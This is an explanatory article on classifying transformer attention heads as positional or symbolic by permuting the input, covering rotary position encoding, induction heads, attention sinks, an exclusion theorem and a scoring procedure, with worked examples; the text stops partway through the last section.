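# Positional and symbolic attention heads: classifying heads by how their attention responds to permuted input

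## Attention heads, word order and earlier ways of labelling heads

An attention head is part of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then combines their information in proportion to those weights. Researchers have long noticed that some heads give more weight to a certain position, such as the token just before, while others give more weight to certain content, such as an earlier mention of the same name.

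Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned this observation into a test. They permute the earlier tokens and compare a head's attention before and after. The head behaves positionally if its attention stays at the same positions, and symbolically if its attention moves with the tokens. They applied the test to several pretrained models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small language model with 208 heads, eight in each of its 26 layers.

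### What a head computes

The query position is the position of the token from which a head attends to the text so far, usually the last token in the prompt. The head multiplies this token's vector by a learned matrix to get the query. It uses two other learned matrices to turn the vector of every available token, including the one at the query position, into a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what would be relevant at this point in the text, a key describes what a token offers as a match, and a value holds the information the head passes on if the match is good.

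The match between query and key is the attention logit, or logit for short. It is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For a query at position i and a key at position j,

λⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

(Most implementations also divide by a constant that depends on the size of the vectors, which changes nothing in what follows.) A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole row of logits into positive weights that add up to one:

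wⱼ = exp(λⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λₖ)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the weights. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, which feeds into the vector at the query position.

In models that generate text one token at a time, the sum in the softmax runs only over tokens up to the query position. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents a head from using words the model has yet to produce. Some older models, which process a finished sentence without continuing it, have no such mask, so their heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

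A head's attention weights determine which tokens it takes information from. A separate calculation, with its own matrices, determines what information it takes from them, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). One can freeze a head's attention weights and study its values alone, or ignore the values and study the weights. The distinction between positional and symbolic behaviour concerns the weights and the logits behind them, so two heads that attend to the same tokens count as the same kind even if they carry quite different information away.

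### Permutation, invariance and equivariance

A permutation reorders the items of a list without adding or dropping any. One permutation of the list "tea, milk, sugar" exchanges the first and third items. The table shows three rules that each assign a number to every place in the list.

| Rule | tea, milk, sugar | sugar, milk, tea | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the places from the left | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | invariant |
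| Count the letters of each word | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | equivariant |
| Keep a running total of letters | 3, 7, 12 | 5, 9, 12 | neither |

The place numbers are invariant because they stay the same when the words move. The letter counts are equivariant because each number moves with its word. In the notation of Cho's lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), a function F is invariant to a transformation T when F(T(X)) = F(X), and equivariant when F(T(X)) = T(F(X)). Equivariance thus means that rearranging before computing gives the same result as rearranging afterwards. The running total satisfies neither equation, and an attention head may satisfy neither as well.

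Summing equivariant outputs gives an invariant result. For example, the three words have twelve letters in total, whatever their order. Attention computes such a sum, which is why it handles word order poorly.

### Attention without position encoding

The logit formula above contains two vectors and no position. If the head attends from the full stop in "Anna paid Ben.", swapping the two names changes neither the query nor any word's key. Each word therefore keeps its logit, although Anna's moves from the first position to the third. The softmax divides by a sum over the same set of numbers, so each word also keeps its weight. The weighted average of the values then contains the same terms in a different order. The head outputs the same vector for "Anna paid Ben." and "Ben paid Anna.", so nothing computed from that vector can recover who paid whom.

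In the terms of the last section, the logits are equivariant and the output at the full stop is invariant. Without a causal mask, reordering the input of an attention layer reorders its whole output in the same way. Cho presents attention as the standard example of a permutation-equivariant block. The property also causes problems outside language. Candogan, Afzal and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves*, which deals with image models. In these models the tokens are patches of a picture, and plain attention has no information about which patches are neighbours. They note that large models with plenty of data can learn this, but small models and models trained on little data do worse.

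Attention with no added information about position is called NoPE, for "no position encoding". A language model with several NoPE layers can still detect word order, because the causal mask lets each word draw only on itself and the words before it. After the first layer, the vector for "Ben" in "Anna paid Ben" can contain information from all three words, whereas in "Ben paid Anna" it contains information only from "Ben". The second layer therefore receives different vectors for the two sentences and can tell them apart. Urrutia and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Kazemnejad and colleagues, accept that causally masked models can in theory recover positions in this way. Citing work by Barbero and colleagues, they add that such models cannot learn some of the attention patterns that researchers find in practice. Each head still ignores the order of the vectors it receives, but the vectors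 themselves now contain information about word order.

### Rotary position encoding

Most designers prefer to supply the position directly. One way, which Cho describes, is to add a vector that stands for "position 1", "position 2" and so on to each token's vector before the head computes queries and keys. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) is more common today, and Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3 all use it. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, instead of adding anything to the token's vector.

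Rotation is easiest to see in two dimensions. If a query or key consists of two numbers (a, b) and stands at position m, RoPE replaces it with

(a cos mθ − b sin mθ, a sin mθ + b cos mθ)

This rotates the vector by the angle mθ without changing its length. The fixed angle θ, called the frequency, is the rotation per position, so the vector for a token at position 10 rotates by 10θ.

What this does to the logit follows from a fact of school geometry: the dot product of two vectors in the plane equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Let the query point in direction α and the key in direction β before any rotation. At positions i and j they end up pointing in directions α + iθ and β + jθ. The logit is then

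λⱼ = |q| |k| cos(β − α − (i − j)θ)

The logit depends on the two positions only through their difference, i − j, the distance from the query back to the key. For example, if the frequency is 30 degrees per token and the query and key have length 1 and point in the same direction before rotation, the logit is 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at one token, 0.5 at two and 0 at three. These values are the same at the start of a prompt and four thousand tokens into it.

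Real queries and keys have many more than two entries. RoPE treats them as a row of two-dimensional pairs, gives each pair its own frequency, from fast to very slow, and the logit is the sum of what all the pairs contribute. Urrutia and colleagues write both cases as one formula, in which an operator U acts once for every position:

L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, j) = ⟨Uʲ K xⱼ, Uⁱ Q xᵢ⟩

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of the two tokens, Q and K are the learned query and key matrices, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The formula describes RoPE when U is a rotation and NoPE when U is the identity.

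The cosine formula also shows why RoPE does not determine whether a head is positional or symbolic. The lengths |q| and |k| and the angle β − α depend on the content of the tokens, while the term (i − j)θ depends on their positions. Training can produce a head in which the content terms hardly vary from one key to the next, so that distance determines the attention scores, or a head that relies on pairs of dimensions that rotate so slowly that distance hardly affects the scores. Both heads have the same architecture, so one has to look at their behaviour to tell them apart.

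### How researchers labelled heads before

An early and influential set of labels comes from machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French. They focused on the encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, which has 48 heads and no causal mask. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. That position was always the word directly before or directly after. In each of these heads, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

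The same group labelled other heads by content. In the first layer of every model they found a head that pointed to the rarest words in a sentence. In models trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest token in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained a sufficiently unusual one. Other heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The labels turned out to be relevant to the model's performance. When Voita and colleagues removed heads step by step, those with clear positional or grammatical roles were the last to go, and an English–Russian model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU (a standard score of translation quality) with 38 of the 48 removed.

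Grammatical labels, however, can be hard to tell apart from positional ones. In English an adjective mostly stands right before its noun, so a head that links nouns to their adjectives will agree most of the time with a head that looks one word to the left. Voita and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing each head with a baseline that always picks the most frequent relative position for the relation, and required the head to do at least 10 per cent better. For verbs and their objects, the best head reached 78 per cent against the baseline's 41, so a fixed distance cannot explain its success. For nouns and their adjectives, it reached 74 per cent against 72, a difference too small to establish whether the head finds adjectives or just the neighbouring word.

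Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, faced the same problem with BERT, a language model widely used at the time that processes whole passages without a causal mask. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they found that four of its 144 heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five others put more than half on the next token. They then tested every head on grammar, treating the word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction of a word's grammatical partner, and compared the results with always choosing the word at the best fixed distance.

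The tenth head in layer 4 responds to content, although its score on compound nouns conceals this. Of all 144 heads in Clark and colleagues' results, it was the best at linking the first part of a compound noun to the second ("stock" to "market"), with an accuracy of 70.4 per cent. A rule that always picks the next word scores 70.2 per cent, because the right word in that construction is usually the next one. But the same head was also the best at linking the auxiliary of a passive verb to the verb itself ("was" to "sold"), and it scored 82.5 per cent on that task while the next-word rule scored 40.5. Layer 4 also contains none of the five heads that Clark and colleagues had singled out for their attention to the next token.

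Work on small models added two labels that are still in common use. Elhage and colleagues analysed transformers with one or two attention layers and little else. In the one-layer models they found a few heads that were "primarily positional", including one that attended to either the current token or the previous one. In two-layer models, such a head can form half of a larger mechanism, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the mechanism continues the pattern by making B more likely as the next token.

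The induction mechanism works in two steps. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token, so the vector of B now also records that A came before it. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second A matches keys that record a preceding A, so the head attends to B and copies it. Olsson and colleagues explain that a single layer cannot do this because an attention logit depends only on the two tokens involved, and B alone does not indicate what preceded it. An induction head thus responds to content that a positional head has added to the token's vector.

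The evidence for the previous-token half of the mechanism goes beyond the look of the weights. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, replicated the finding in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention of a previous-token head with an idealised version that always looks exactly one place back. This recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost by removing the head altogether. A simple idealised version of the induction head recovered about 65 per cent, and a refinement that also matches two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. In that small model, at least, the positional label describes the previous-token head almost completely, while the account of the induction head leaves out a good deal.

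Olsson and colleagues also required an induction head to show its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. On ordinary text, a head might look at B merely because B often follows A, and random tokens remove this possibility. They do not rule out a head that relies only on position. If a sequence of 50 random tokens repeats once, the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token is always exactly 49 places back, so a head that simply looked 49 places back would produce the same attention pattern. It is hard to see why training would create such a head. Varying the sequence length would distinguish it from an induction head, but the pattern at any single length fits both.

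### One attention map, two explanations

A four-token example illustrates this general difficulty. Suppose a head attends from the last token of "tea milk sugar and", with a logit of 3 for "milk" and 0 for each of the other tokens, including "and" itself. The softmax gives "milk" a weight of 0.87 and each of the others 0.04.

These numbers could come from a head that always favours the token two places back or from one that favours the word "milk" wherever it appears. Both heads would produce the same logits, so this map alone cannot distinguish them. Swapping "tea" and "milk" while leaving the other words in place would show the difference.

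| Prompt | Head that favours two places back | Head that favours "milk" |
|---|---|---|
| tea milk sugar and | 0.04, **0.87**, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, **0.87**, 0.04, 0.04 |
| milk tea sugar and | 0.04, **0.87**, 0.04, 0.04 | **0.87**, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |

The first head's weights stay at the same positions, so its attention now falls on "tea". The second head's weights move to the front with "milk". A third head could respond to "milk" only at a distance of two. After the exchange, "milk" would no longer be at that distance, so the head's attention would spread evenly and neither label would fit it.

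Collecting more text is a limited remedy, because averages over thousands of sentences separate place from content only where the language itself does. The adjectives and compound nouns show that it often does not. A permutation breaks the connection by rearranging the earlier tokens while keeping the query and the set of tokens the same. Not every permutation is informative. Exchanging "tea" and "sugar", for example, would leave "milk" two places back, and the first two heads would again agree. Urrutia and colleagues therefore state their definitions over all permutations of the earlier tokens, and for the logits, before the softmax mixes the tokens' scores together.

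## Defining the two behaviours by permuting the keys

Let x₁, …, xᵢ be the vectors that enter the head at positions 1 to i of a fixed prompt, where i is the query position. Let L(xᵢ, i, xₖ, j) be the logit that xₖ would get at position j. In the prompt, each vector is at its own position, so the head computes only the logits with k = j. The definition compares these with the logits that the same vectors would get at other positions.

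Urrutia and colleagues let π run through all permutations of the i − 1 positions before the query. A head acts positionally on this input at this query position if, for every π and every earlier position j,

L(xᵢ, i, x_π(j), j) = L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, j)

On the left, position j holds the vector that the permutation has brought there, and the logit at j must be the same as before. The head acts symbolically if, again for every π and every j,

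L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, π(j)) = L(xᵢ, i, xⱼ, j)

Here the vector xⱼ has moved to position π(j) and must keep its logit. Both conditions leave the query and the key at the query's own position unchanged.

The definition permutes the keys before RoPE rotates them, so a key that moves from position 2 to position 7 gets the rotation for position 7. If the keys were permuted after rotation, each would keep its logit, and every RoPE head would count as symbolic.

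### The logit table

All the logits in the definition fit into a square table with one row per earlier token and one column per position. The cell in row k and column j holds the logit that token k would get at position j. The diagonal holds the logits the head computes on the actual prompt.

A permutation can bring any token to any position, so a head acts positionally if every column of the table is constant, meaning that the logit at a position is the same whichever token is there. It acts symbolically if every row is constant, meaning that each token has the same logit wherever it is.

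The prompt "tea milk sugar and" from the previous section, with "and" as the query, gives a three-by-three table. The rows for three heads are below. Each row lists one token's logits at positions 1, 2 and 3, with the diagonal in bold.

| Token | Head that favours two places back | Head that favours "milk" | Head that favours "milk" only two places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | **0**, 3, 0 | **0**, 0, 0 | **0**, 0, 0 |
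| milk | 0, **3**, 0 | 3, **3**, 3 | 0, **3**, 0 |
| sugar | 0, 3, **0** | 0, 0, **0** | 0, 0, **0** |

The diagonals are identical, so the three heads produce the same attention map on this prompt. Away from the diagonal, the head that favours the position two places back has constant columns, and the head that favours "milk" has constant rows. The head that depends on both the word and the distance has neither.

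The table also shows that checking the definition does not require trying every order of the tokens. Twenty earlier tokens have more than two quintillion possible orders, but the table has only 400 cells. Swapping tokens j and k fills in two of them, the logit of k at position j and that of j at position k, so pairwise swaps eventually cover the whole table. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, that testing only these swaps loses no generality.

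### One head, one input, one query position

The definition applies to a head on a particular input at a particular query position, and the same head can get a different label on another input or at another position. If a prompt repeats a single word, all the earlier keys in the first layer are the same before rotation, so the rows of the table are identical. Every RoPE head acts positionally on such a prompt, including one that picks out names in ordinary text. A head without position encoding also has constant rows there, so it acts both positionally and symbolically and gives every earlier token the same weight.

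The query may also decide where a positional head looks. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues construct a head that reads a number at the query position and attends that many places back. Its key matrix turns every token into the same vector v. Its query matrix turns the number s into v rotated backwards by s steps, and the logit at position j, seen from position n, comes to

|v|² cos((n − j − s)θ)

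The logit is largest where n − j = s, which is s places back. The head attends three places back from a "3" and five places back from a "5", so it uses the content of the query. But for any one query the logit depends only on j, so every column is constant and the head acts positionally. The definition does not cover how the logits would change with a different query.

Fixing s at 1 for every query gives a previous-token head, the simplest example of positional behaviour. With a frequency of 30 degrees and |v|² = 10, the logit is 10 for the previous token, 8.7 for the query's own position and for the token two places back, and 5 for the token three places back. In a four-token prompt, the previous token gets about 65 per cent of the attention. A longer v would increase that share. This frequency only works for prompts of up to 13 tokens, because a token 13 places back is rotated a full circle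 relative to the previous token and gets the same logit.

### The exclusion principle

A head can act both positionally and symbolically only if all cells of its table are equal, because its rows and its columns must both be constant. Real heads rarely meet either condition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues prove a version for heads that come close to meeting both, and call it the positional-symbolic exclusion principle.

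The theorem needs a measure of how far a head is from each behaviour. Let C be the average, over all cells of the table, of the squared difference between a cell and the diagonal cell in the same column. Let R be the corresponding average for rows. C is zero exactly when the head acts positionally, and R is zero exactly when it acts symbolically. The theorem states that the variance of the logits on the diagonal is at most the sum of the two:

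Var(λ) ≤ C + R

The paper uses different formulas for C and R. It lists the change in every logit under every permutation as one long vector, δ^pos for the positional condition and δ^sym for the symbolic one, and divides each vector's squared length by its number of entries, which is (n − 1)! · (n − 1) for a query at position n. The result is the same because, across all permutations, each position receives each of the earlier tokens equally often.

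The proof takes only a few lines. Write aₖⱼ for the cell in row k and column j. To get from the diagonal cell aⱼⱼ to another diagonal cell aₖₖ, one can go through aₖⱼ, which shares a column with the former and a row with the latter:

aⱼⱼ − aₖₖ = (aⱼⱼ − aₖⱼ) + (aₖⱼ − aₖₖ)

The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so squaring both sides and averaging over all pairs j and k gives at most 2C + 2R on the right. The left side becomes the average squared difference between two diagonal logits drawn at random, which is twice their variance. Dividing by two gives the theorem.

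This argument holds for any square table of numbers, so it applies to any head whose logits depend on the two tokens and their positions, even if the head doesn't use RoPE or dot products. In each of the three tables for "tea milk sugar and", the diagonal has variance 2. The head that favours two places back has C = 0 and R = 4, the head that favours "milk" has C = 4 and R = 0, and the head that needs both has C = 2 and R = 2. In general, if a head is purely positional or purely symbolic, as the first two are, its distance from the other behaviour is twice the variance of its logits, so the more it distinguishes between the earlier tokens, the further it is from the other behaviour.

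The theorem covers only the tokens before the query. For example, a head could put 95 per cent of its attention on the query's own position and divide the rest evenly among the earlier tokens. That head acts both positionally and symbolically, though its overall attention is far from even.

### How tight the bound is

Suppose a head's logit is the sum of a value for the token and a value for the position. Let three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and let positions 1, 2 and 3 also have the values 0, 1 and 2. In the table below, the middle column gives this head's logits, and the right-hand column gives the logits for a head with the same token values but the position values reversed to 2, 1 and 0.

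| Token | Position values 0, 1, 2 | Position values 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| first | **0**, 1, 2 | **2**, 1, 0 |
| second | 1, **2**, 3 | 3, **2**, 1 |
| third | 2, 3, **4** | 4, 3, **2** |

With the position values 0, 1 and 2, the diagonal logits are 0, 2 and 4, and their variance is 8/3. C and R are both 4/3, so the variance equals the bound, and the constant in the bound cannot be made smaller. Equality requires each cell's logit to be the average of the diagonal logits in its row and column, as it is here.

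Reversing the position values makes all three diagonal logits equal to 2, so the head gives the earlier tokens equal weights. C and R are still 4/3 each, and the head is as far from both behaviours as before. Swapping the first and third tokens changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the token now in front receives 87 per cent of the attention that goes to the three. By the exclusion principle, a head close to both behaviours must have nearly equal logits. The converse is therefore false, since a head can have equal logits on a prompt without being close to either behaviour.

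"Close" also needs care in long prompts, because C and R are averages over the whole table. Suppose a head reading 1,000 earlier tokens adds 5 to the logit of one particular token and 5 to the logit at the position where that token stands, with all other logits at zero. The token's logit is then 10, which gives it about 96 per cent of the attention, yet C and R are only about 0.05 each because nearly all cells in the table are zero. If the token moved elsewhere, it and its old position would each get about 11 per cent of the attention. The bound still holds, but one of 1,000 logits can dominate even when their variance is small. The theorem guarantees even attention only when C and R are exactly zero, or small enough for the number of tokens. The scores that Urrutia and colleagues use in practice reduce this problem by giving more weight to exchanges that involve large differences in attention.

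### Position inside the vectors

A head without position encoding (NoPE) acts symbolically on every input, because its logit formula has no position term. *Positional Attention*, a study of how transformers learn to carry out algorithms, examines the opposite extreme, heads whose attention weights depend only on position encodings. Such a head acts positionally on every input.

"Symbolic" here means that the logit follows the vector, whatever the vector contains, so the label applies to NoPE heads even when they use positional information. Because of the causal mask, the vector for a word in layer 5 of a deep model may well contain information about the word's position. A head in that layer could use this information to attend to the fourth word of every prompt. It would still act symbolically by the definition, because the permutation moves whole vectors, including any information they contain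 about their original positions.

Models that add position vectors to the token vectors, as GPT-2 does, raise the same issue in the first layer. If xₖ stands for the sum of the two, the logit depends on nothing else, and all heads act symbolically. If xₖ stands for the token alone and pⱼ for the position vector, the logit for a query q is (leaving aside the normalisation that models usually apply first)

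q · K(xₖ + pⱼ) = q · Kxₖ + q · Kpⱼ

When a model adds positions to its token vectors, each input vector is a token value plus a position value. A head can then act positionally, symbolically or in neither way, depending on whether the experimenter permutes the vectors before or after adding the positions. RoPE avoids this ambiguity in the first layer, because the position enters only when the head computes the logit.

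Induction heads show why the distinction matters even with RoPE. Take the prompt "A B C D A", with the second A as the query. B's vector already records that A came before it, and the induction head looks for that record. In an idealised induction head, the outcome depends on what one exchanges:

| Exchange | Where the attention falls | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | B at position 2 | |
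| The vectors at positions 2 and 4 | B's vector, now at position 4 | Symbolic |
| The words B and D, giving "A D C B A" | D at position 2 | Positional |
| The pairs "A B" and "C D", giving "C D A B A" | B at position 4 | Symbolic |

The definition tests a head by exchanging the vectors. B's vector keeps its record of the preceding A, so the attention follows it, and the head is symbolic. Exchanging the words B and D in the prompt instead makes the model recompute the vectors. D now comes after A, so D's vector acquires the record that the head attends to, and the attention stays at position 2. From this experiment alone, the head would appear positional. Exchanging whole pairs keeps each word next to its partner and gives the same result as exchanging the vectors.

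Urrutia and colleagues define the two behaviours by permuting vectors but measure them in pretrained models by permuting the prompt. They use prompts made of statements such as "Alice likes the color Red" and swap whole statements. An induction head that relies on neighbouring words within a statement should therefore also be measured as symbolic. A head that relies on the end of the preceding statement might not, because the swap changes which statement comes before. In the first layer, permuting the vectors is equivalent to permuting the prompt, because no earlier layer has mixed the tokens.

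### Attention sinks

In large language models, many heads put much of their attention on the first token, even if it has little to do with the text that follows. This pattern is called an attention sink. Many models start every text with a beginning-of-sequence marker, so the heads might be responding to the marker or to the first position.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated the two by swapping the marker with the token at position 16. They used 100 64-token Wikipedia passages and counted a head as having a sink at a position if its average attention there exceeded 0.3. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink at each position before and after the swap.

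| Model | Position 1, before | Position 1, after | Position 16, before | Position 16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93 | 92 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99 | 89 | 0 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98 | 17 | 0 | 64 |

The percentages may add up to more than 100 because a head can have a sink at both positions. In the two Llama models, most heads keep a sink at the first position even though an ordinary word is now there, and many also have a sink at the marker's new position. In Mistral, the sink mostly moves with the marker. This test on the words of the prompt therefore gives a mixed result for Llama and a largely symbolic one for Mistral.

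The sink that stays at position 1 looks like positional behaviour, but RoPE seems to contribute little to it. Kiya and colleagues removed the marker and gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In Llama-2-7B, 93 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token both with and without this change. In Llama-3.2-3B the share fell from 92 to 91 per cent, and in Qwen2-7B from 82 to 79. In Pythia-1B it rose slightly. (Mistral is uninformative here, as only 3 per cent of its heads had such a sink without the marker in the first place.)

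This experiment compares two cells in the first token's row of the logit table, its logit at position 1 and its logit at some other position. The attention barely changes, so the first token's vector attracts attention even when it is assigned a different position. One would expect this if the row is nearly constant, which is close to the symbolic condition. However, the test covers only one row and counts heads above a threshold instead of measuring logits.

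An ordinary word acquires such a vector merely by coming first, which *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces to the causal mask. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every layer it puts all its attention on itself and receives its own value vector unmixed. Later tokens receive averages of several value vectors, which partly cancel when they point in different directions, so the first token's attention output tends to be longer. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of this output is 0.87 for the first token, 0.73 for the fifth and 0.59 for the sixty-fifth.

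The difference is small, but Peng and colleagues found that later layers amplify it. Within two transformer blocks, the first token's vector becomes very large and points in nearly the same direction whatever the word. That direction then lets heads throughout the rest of the model distinguish it from other tokens. If this account is right, forcing a later token to attend only to itself should create a sink there too. Kiya and colleagues did this at position 16, again without the marker. The share of heads with a sink there rose from almost zero to 74 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and 51 per cent in Qwen2-7B, but only to 15 per cent in Mistral.

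Sinks at the first position thus resemble induction heads in that an earlier part of the model has turned a fact about word order into part of a token's vector. Permuting the words gives the new first token this special vector, so attention stays at position 1. Permuting the vectors deep in the model would instead move the special vector, and the rotation experiment suggests that most of the attention would move with it. A sink can be described as positional or symbolic, but "symbolic" fits the formal definition better because that definition concerns the vectors.

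How much the sink depends on the marker varies with the model and its training. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the marker always in front lost the sink without it, while models trained without the marker formed a sink at whichever token came first. Peng and colleagues argue that averages over all layers obscure differences between layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the marker lowers the share of heads with a sink from 90 to 79 per cent overall, but only from 92 to 91 per cent outside the first two layers. In Mistral, it lowers the overall share from 87 to 2 per cent. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which tokens can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, so the first token soon drops out of reach.

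Other experiments are also evidence against a single explanation. In training runs in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token placed near the start of every text became the sink in place of the first token, but the first token became the sink again when the fixed token was about 16 or more places in. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink, but other models have sinks without them.

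### Whether all heads decompose into pure ones

Urrutia and colleagues conjecture at the end of their 2025 paper that positional and symbolic behaviour may be the building blocks of all attention heads, so that one could decompose any head into simpler heads, each purely positional or purely symbolic. They do not specify what kind of decomposition they mean, and whether the conjecture is true depends on that.

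The simplest way to combine two heads is to add their logits. A purely symbolic head has one value per token and a purely positional head has one value per position, so their sum has the form of the worked example above. Some useful heads have this form. For example, Urrutia and colleagues construct one that finds the latest of several matches, which neither kind of pure head can do. One part of its key and query has frequency zero and compares the tokens. Another part rotates slowly and adds a bonus for recent positions, small enough that a recent token without a match never outscores a matching one.

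Suppose such a head attends from a "milk" in a list, with "milk tea milk" before it. If a match adds 3 to the logit and the three positions add 0, 0.5 and 1, the logits are 3, 0.5 and 4, so the third position gets the most attention. Exchanging the two earlier copies of "milk" leaves the logits unchanged. Exchanging "tea" with the later "milk" gives 3, 3.5 and 1, so the most attention follows that "milk" to the second position. The head acts in neither way on this input, although its logits are the sum of those of a purely symbolic head and a purely positional one. Adding the two heads' logits before the softmax is equivalent to multiplying their attention weights and rescaling the products to add up to one.

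However, some heads' logits cannot be written as a token value plus a position value. In such a sum, the gap between two tokens' logits is the same at every position. For the head that favours "milk" only two places back, the logit for "milk" is 3 higher than the logit for "tea" at position 2 but equal to it at positions 1 and 3. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the token depends on the position.

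Interactions are built into RoPE. With φ for the angle between the key and the query before rotation, the logit for a single frequency expands to

|q| |k| cos φ cos((i − j)θ) + |q| |k| sin φ sin((i − j)θ)

Each term is a product of a factor that depends on the key and a factor that depends on its position. For example, Urrutia and colleagues analyse a simple retrieval head that distinguishes a sought token from a filler token. Its logit at position j in a prompt of length n is sin(πj/n) for the sought token and −sin(πj/n) for the filler. With n = 4, the sought token leads by 1.41 at position 1, 2 at position 2 and 1.41 at position 3. Because this lead changes with position, the head is a counterexample if "decompose" means writing the logits as a sum of purely symbolic and purely positional ones.

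Allowing products as well as sums would make the conjecture true but trivial, because any table of numbers is a sum of products of a token factor and a position factor. Each token gets its own product, in which the token factor is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the position factor is the token's row. Every head would then decompose into pure parts, however strongly token and position interacted.

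A more interesting version would let pure heads divide the work, perhaps over several layers. To detect "milk" two places back, a positional head could fetch the token there, and a later step could check whether it was "milk". The attention map would differ from that of the original head, which spreads its attention evenly when "milk" is elsewhere, but the model would obtain the same information. The induction mechanism already divides its work this way between a positional head and a symbolic one. The logit table alone is not enough to prove or disprove this version. One would have to specify how many additional heads and layers the decomposition may use, and whether it must reproduce the head's output exactly or only the information the model needs.

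How much interaction trained heads contain is a separate, empirical question. To measure it from the table, one subtracts from each cell the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. For a sum of a symbolic and a positional head, every cell becomes zero. For the head that favours "milk" only two places back, this leaves 4/3 in the cell for "milk" two places back and smaller remainders in all the others.

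## Computing the positional and symbolic scores

Trained heads rarely meet either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues give each head two scores between 0 and 1. They swap parts of the input and measure how much the head's attention stays in place (the positional score) and how much it moves with the swapped parts (the symbolic score). The two scores are the head's coordinates in what they call the positional-symbolic plane.

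### The procedure

For pretrained models, the prompt contains 256 statements such as "Bob likes the color Blue", one per line, followed by a question about one of the people. It ends with an unfinished answer for the model to complete, such as "Alice likes the color". The last "color" is the query position. This task was chosen because a model could plausibly solve it with a combination of positional and symbolic mechanisms, and because the relevant statement can be placed anywhere in the list.

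Each statement is a block. If block k covers the positions Iₖ, and Dₜ is the attention weight at position t, the block's average attention is

dₖ = (1/|Iₖ|) Σ Dₜ, summed over all t in Iₖ

The next step is to exchange statements i and j, run the model on the new prompt and compute the averages d′ in the same way. The comparison uses only positions i and j. If the attention has stayed at the same positions, the new pair (d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ) equals the old pair (dᵢ, dⱼ). If it has moved with the statements, the new pair equals the reversed pair (dⱼ, dᵢ).

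Real heads fall somewhere in between, so the scores use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. (It cannot be negative here, because attention weights are never negative.) One swap gives two numbers:

p = cos[(d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ), (dᵢ, dⱼ)]

s = cos[(d′ᵢ, d′ⱼ), (dⱼ, dᵢ)]

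Swapping two statements that get the same attention reveals little, since the old pair and its reverse are then identical. Urrutia and colleagues therefore give more weight to swaps between statements with very different averages:

αᵢⱼ = exp(|dᵢ − dⱼ|/τ) / Σ exp(|dₖ − dₗ|/τ)

The sum runs over all the swaps in use. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour large differences. The head's positional score on this input is the weighted average of p over all swaps, and its symbolic score is the weighted average of s. Both can then be averaged over several inputs.

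With 256 statements there are 32,640 possible swaps, and testing each one takes a new run of the model. Urrutia and colleagues select nine evenly spaced statements, ask about each one, and use nine permutations per question. Nine statements would allow 36 swaps, so they probably move only the statement with the answer, once to each of the nine places, including its own.

In the 2026 follow-up, Urrutia and colleagues apply the scores to small models whose prompts have 16 tokens before the query. They swap single tokens, so they don't need block averages, and each prompt has only 120 possible swaps.

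### Worked examples

Suppose two single-token blocks have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and after the swap the same two places have 0.5 and 0.2. The pairs have lengths 0.608 and 0.539, whose product is 0.328. The two numbers for this swap are

p = (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.1) / 0.328 = 0.98

s = (0.5 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.6) / 0.328 = 0.52

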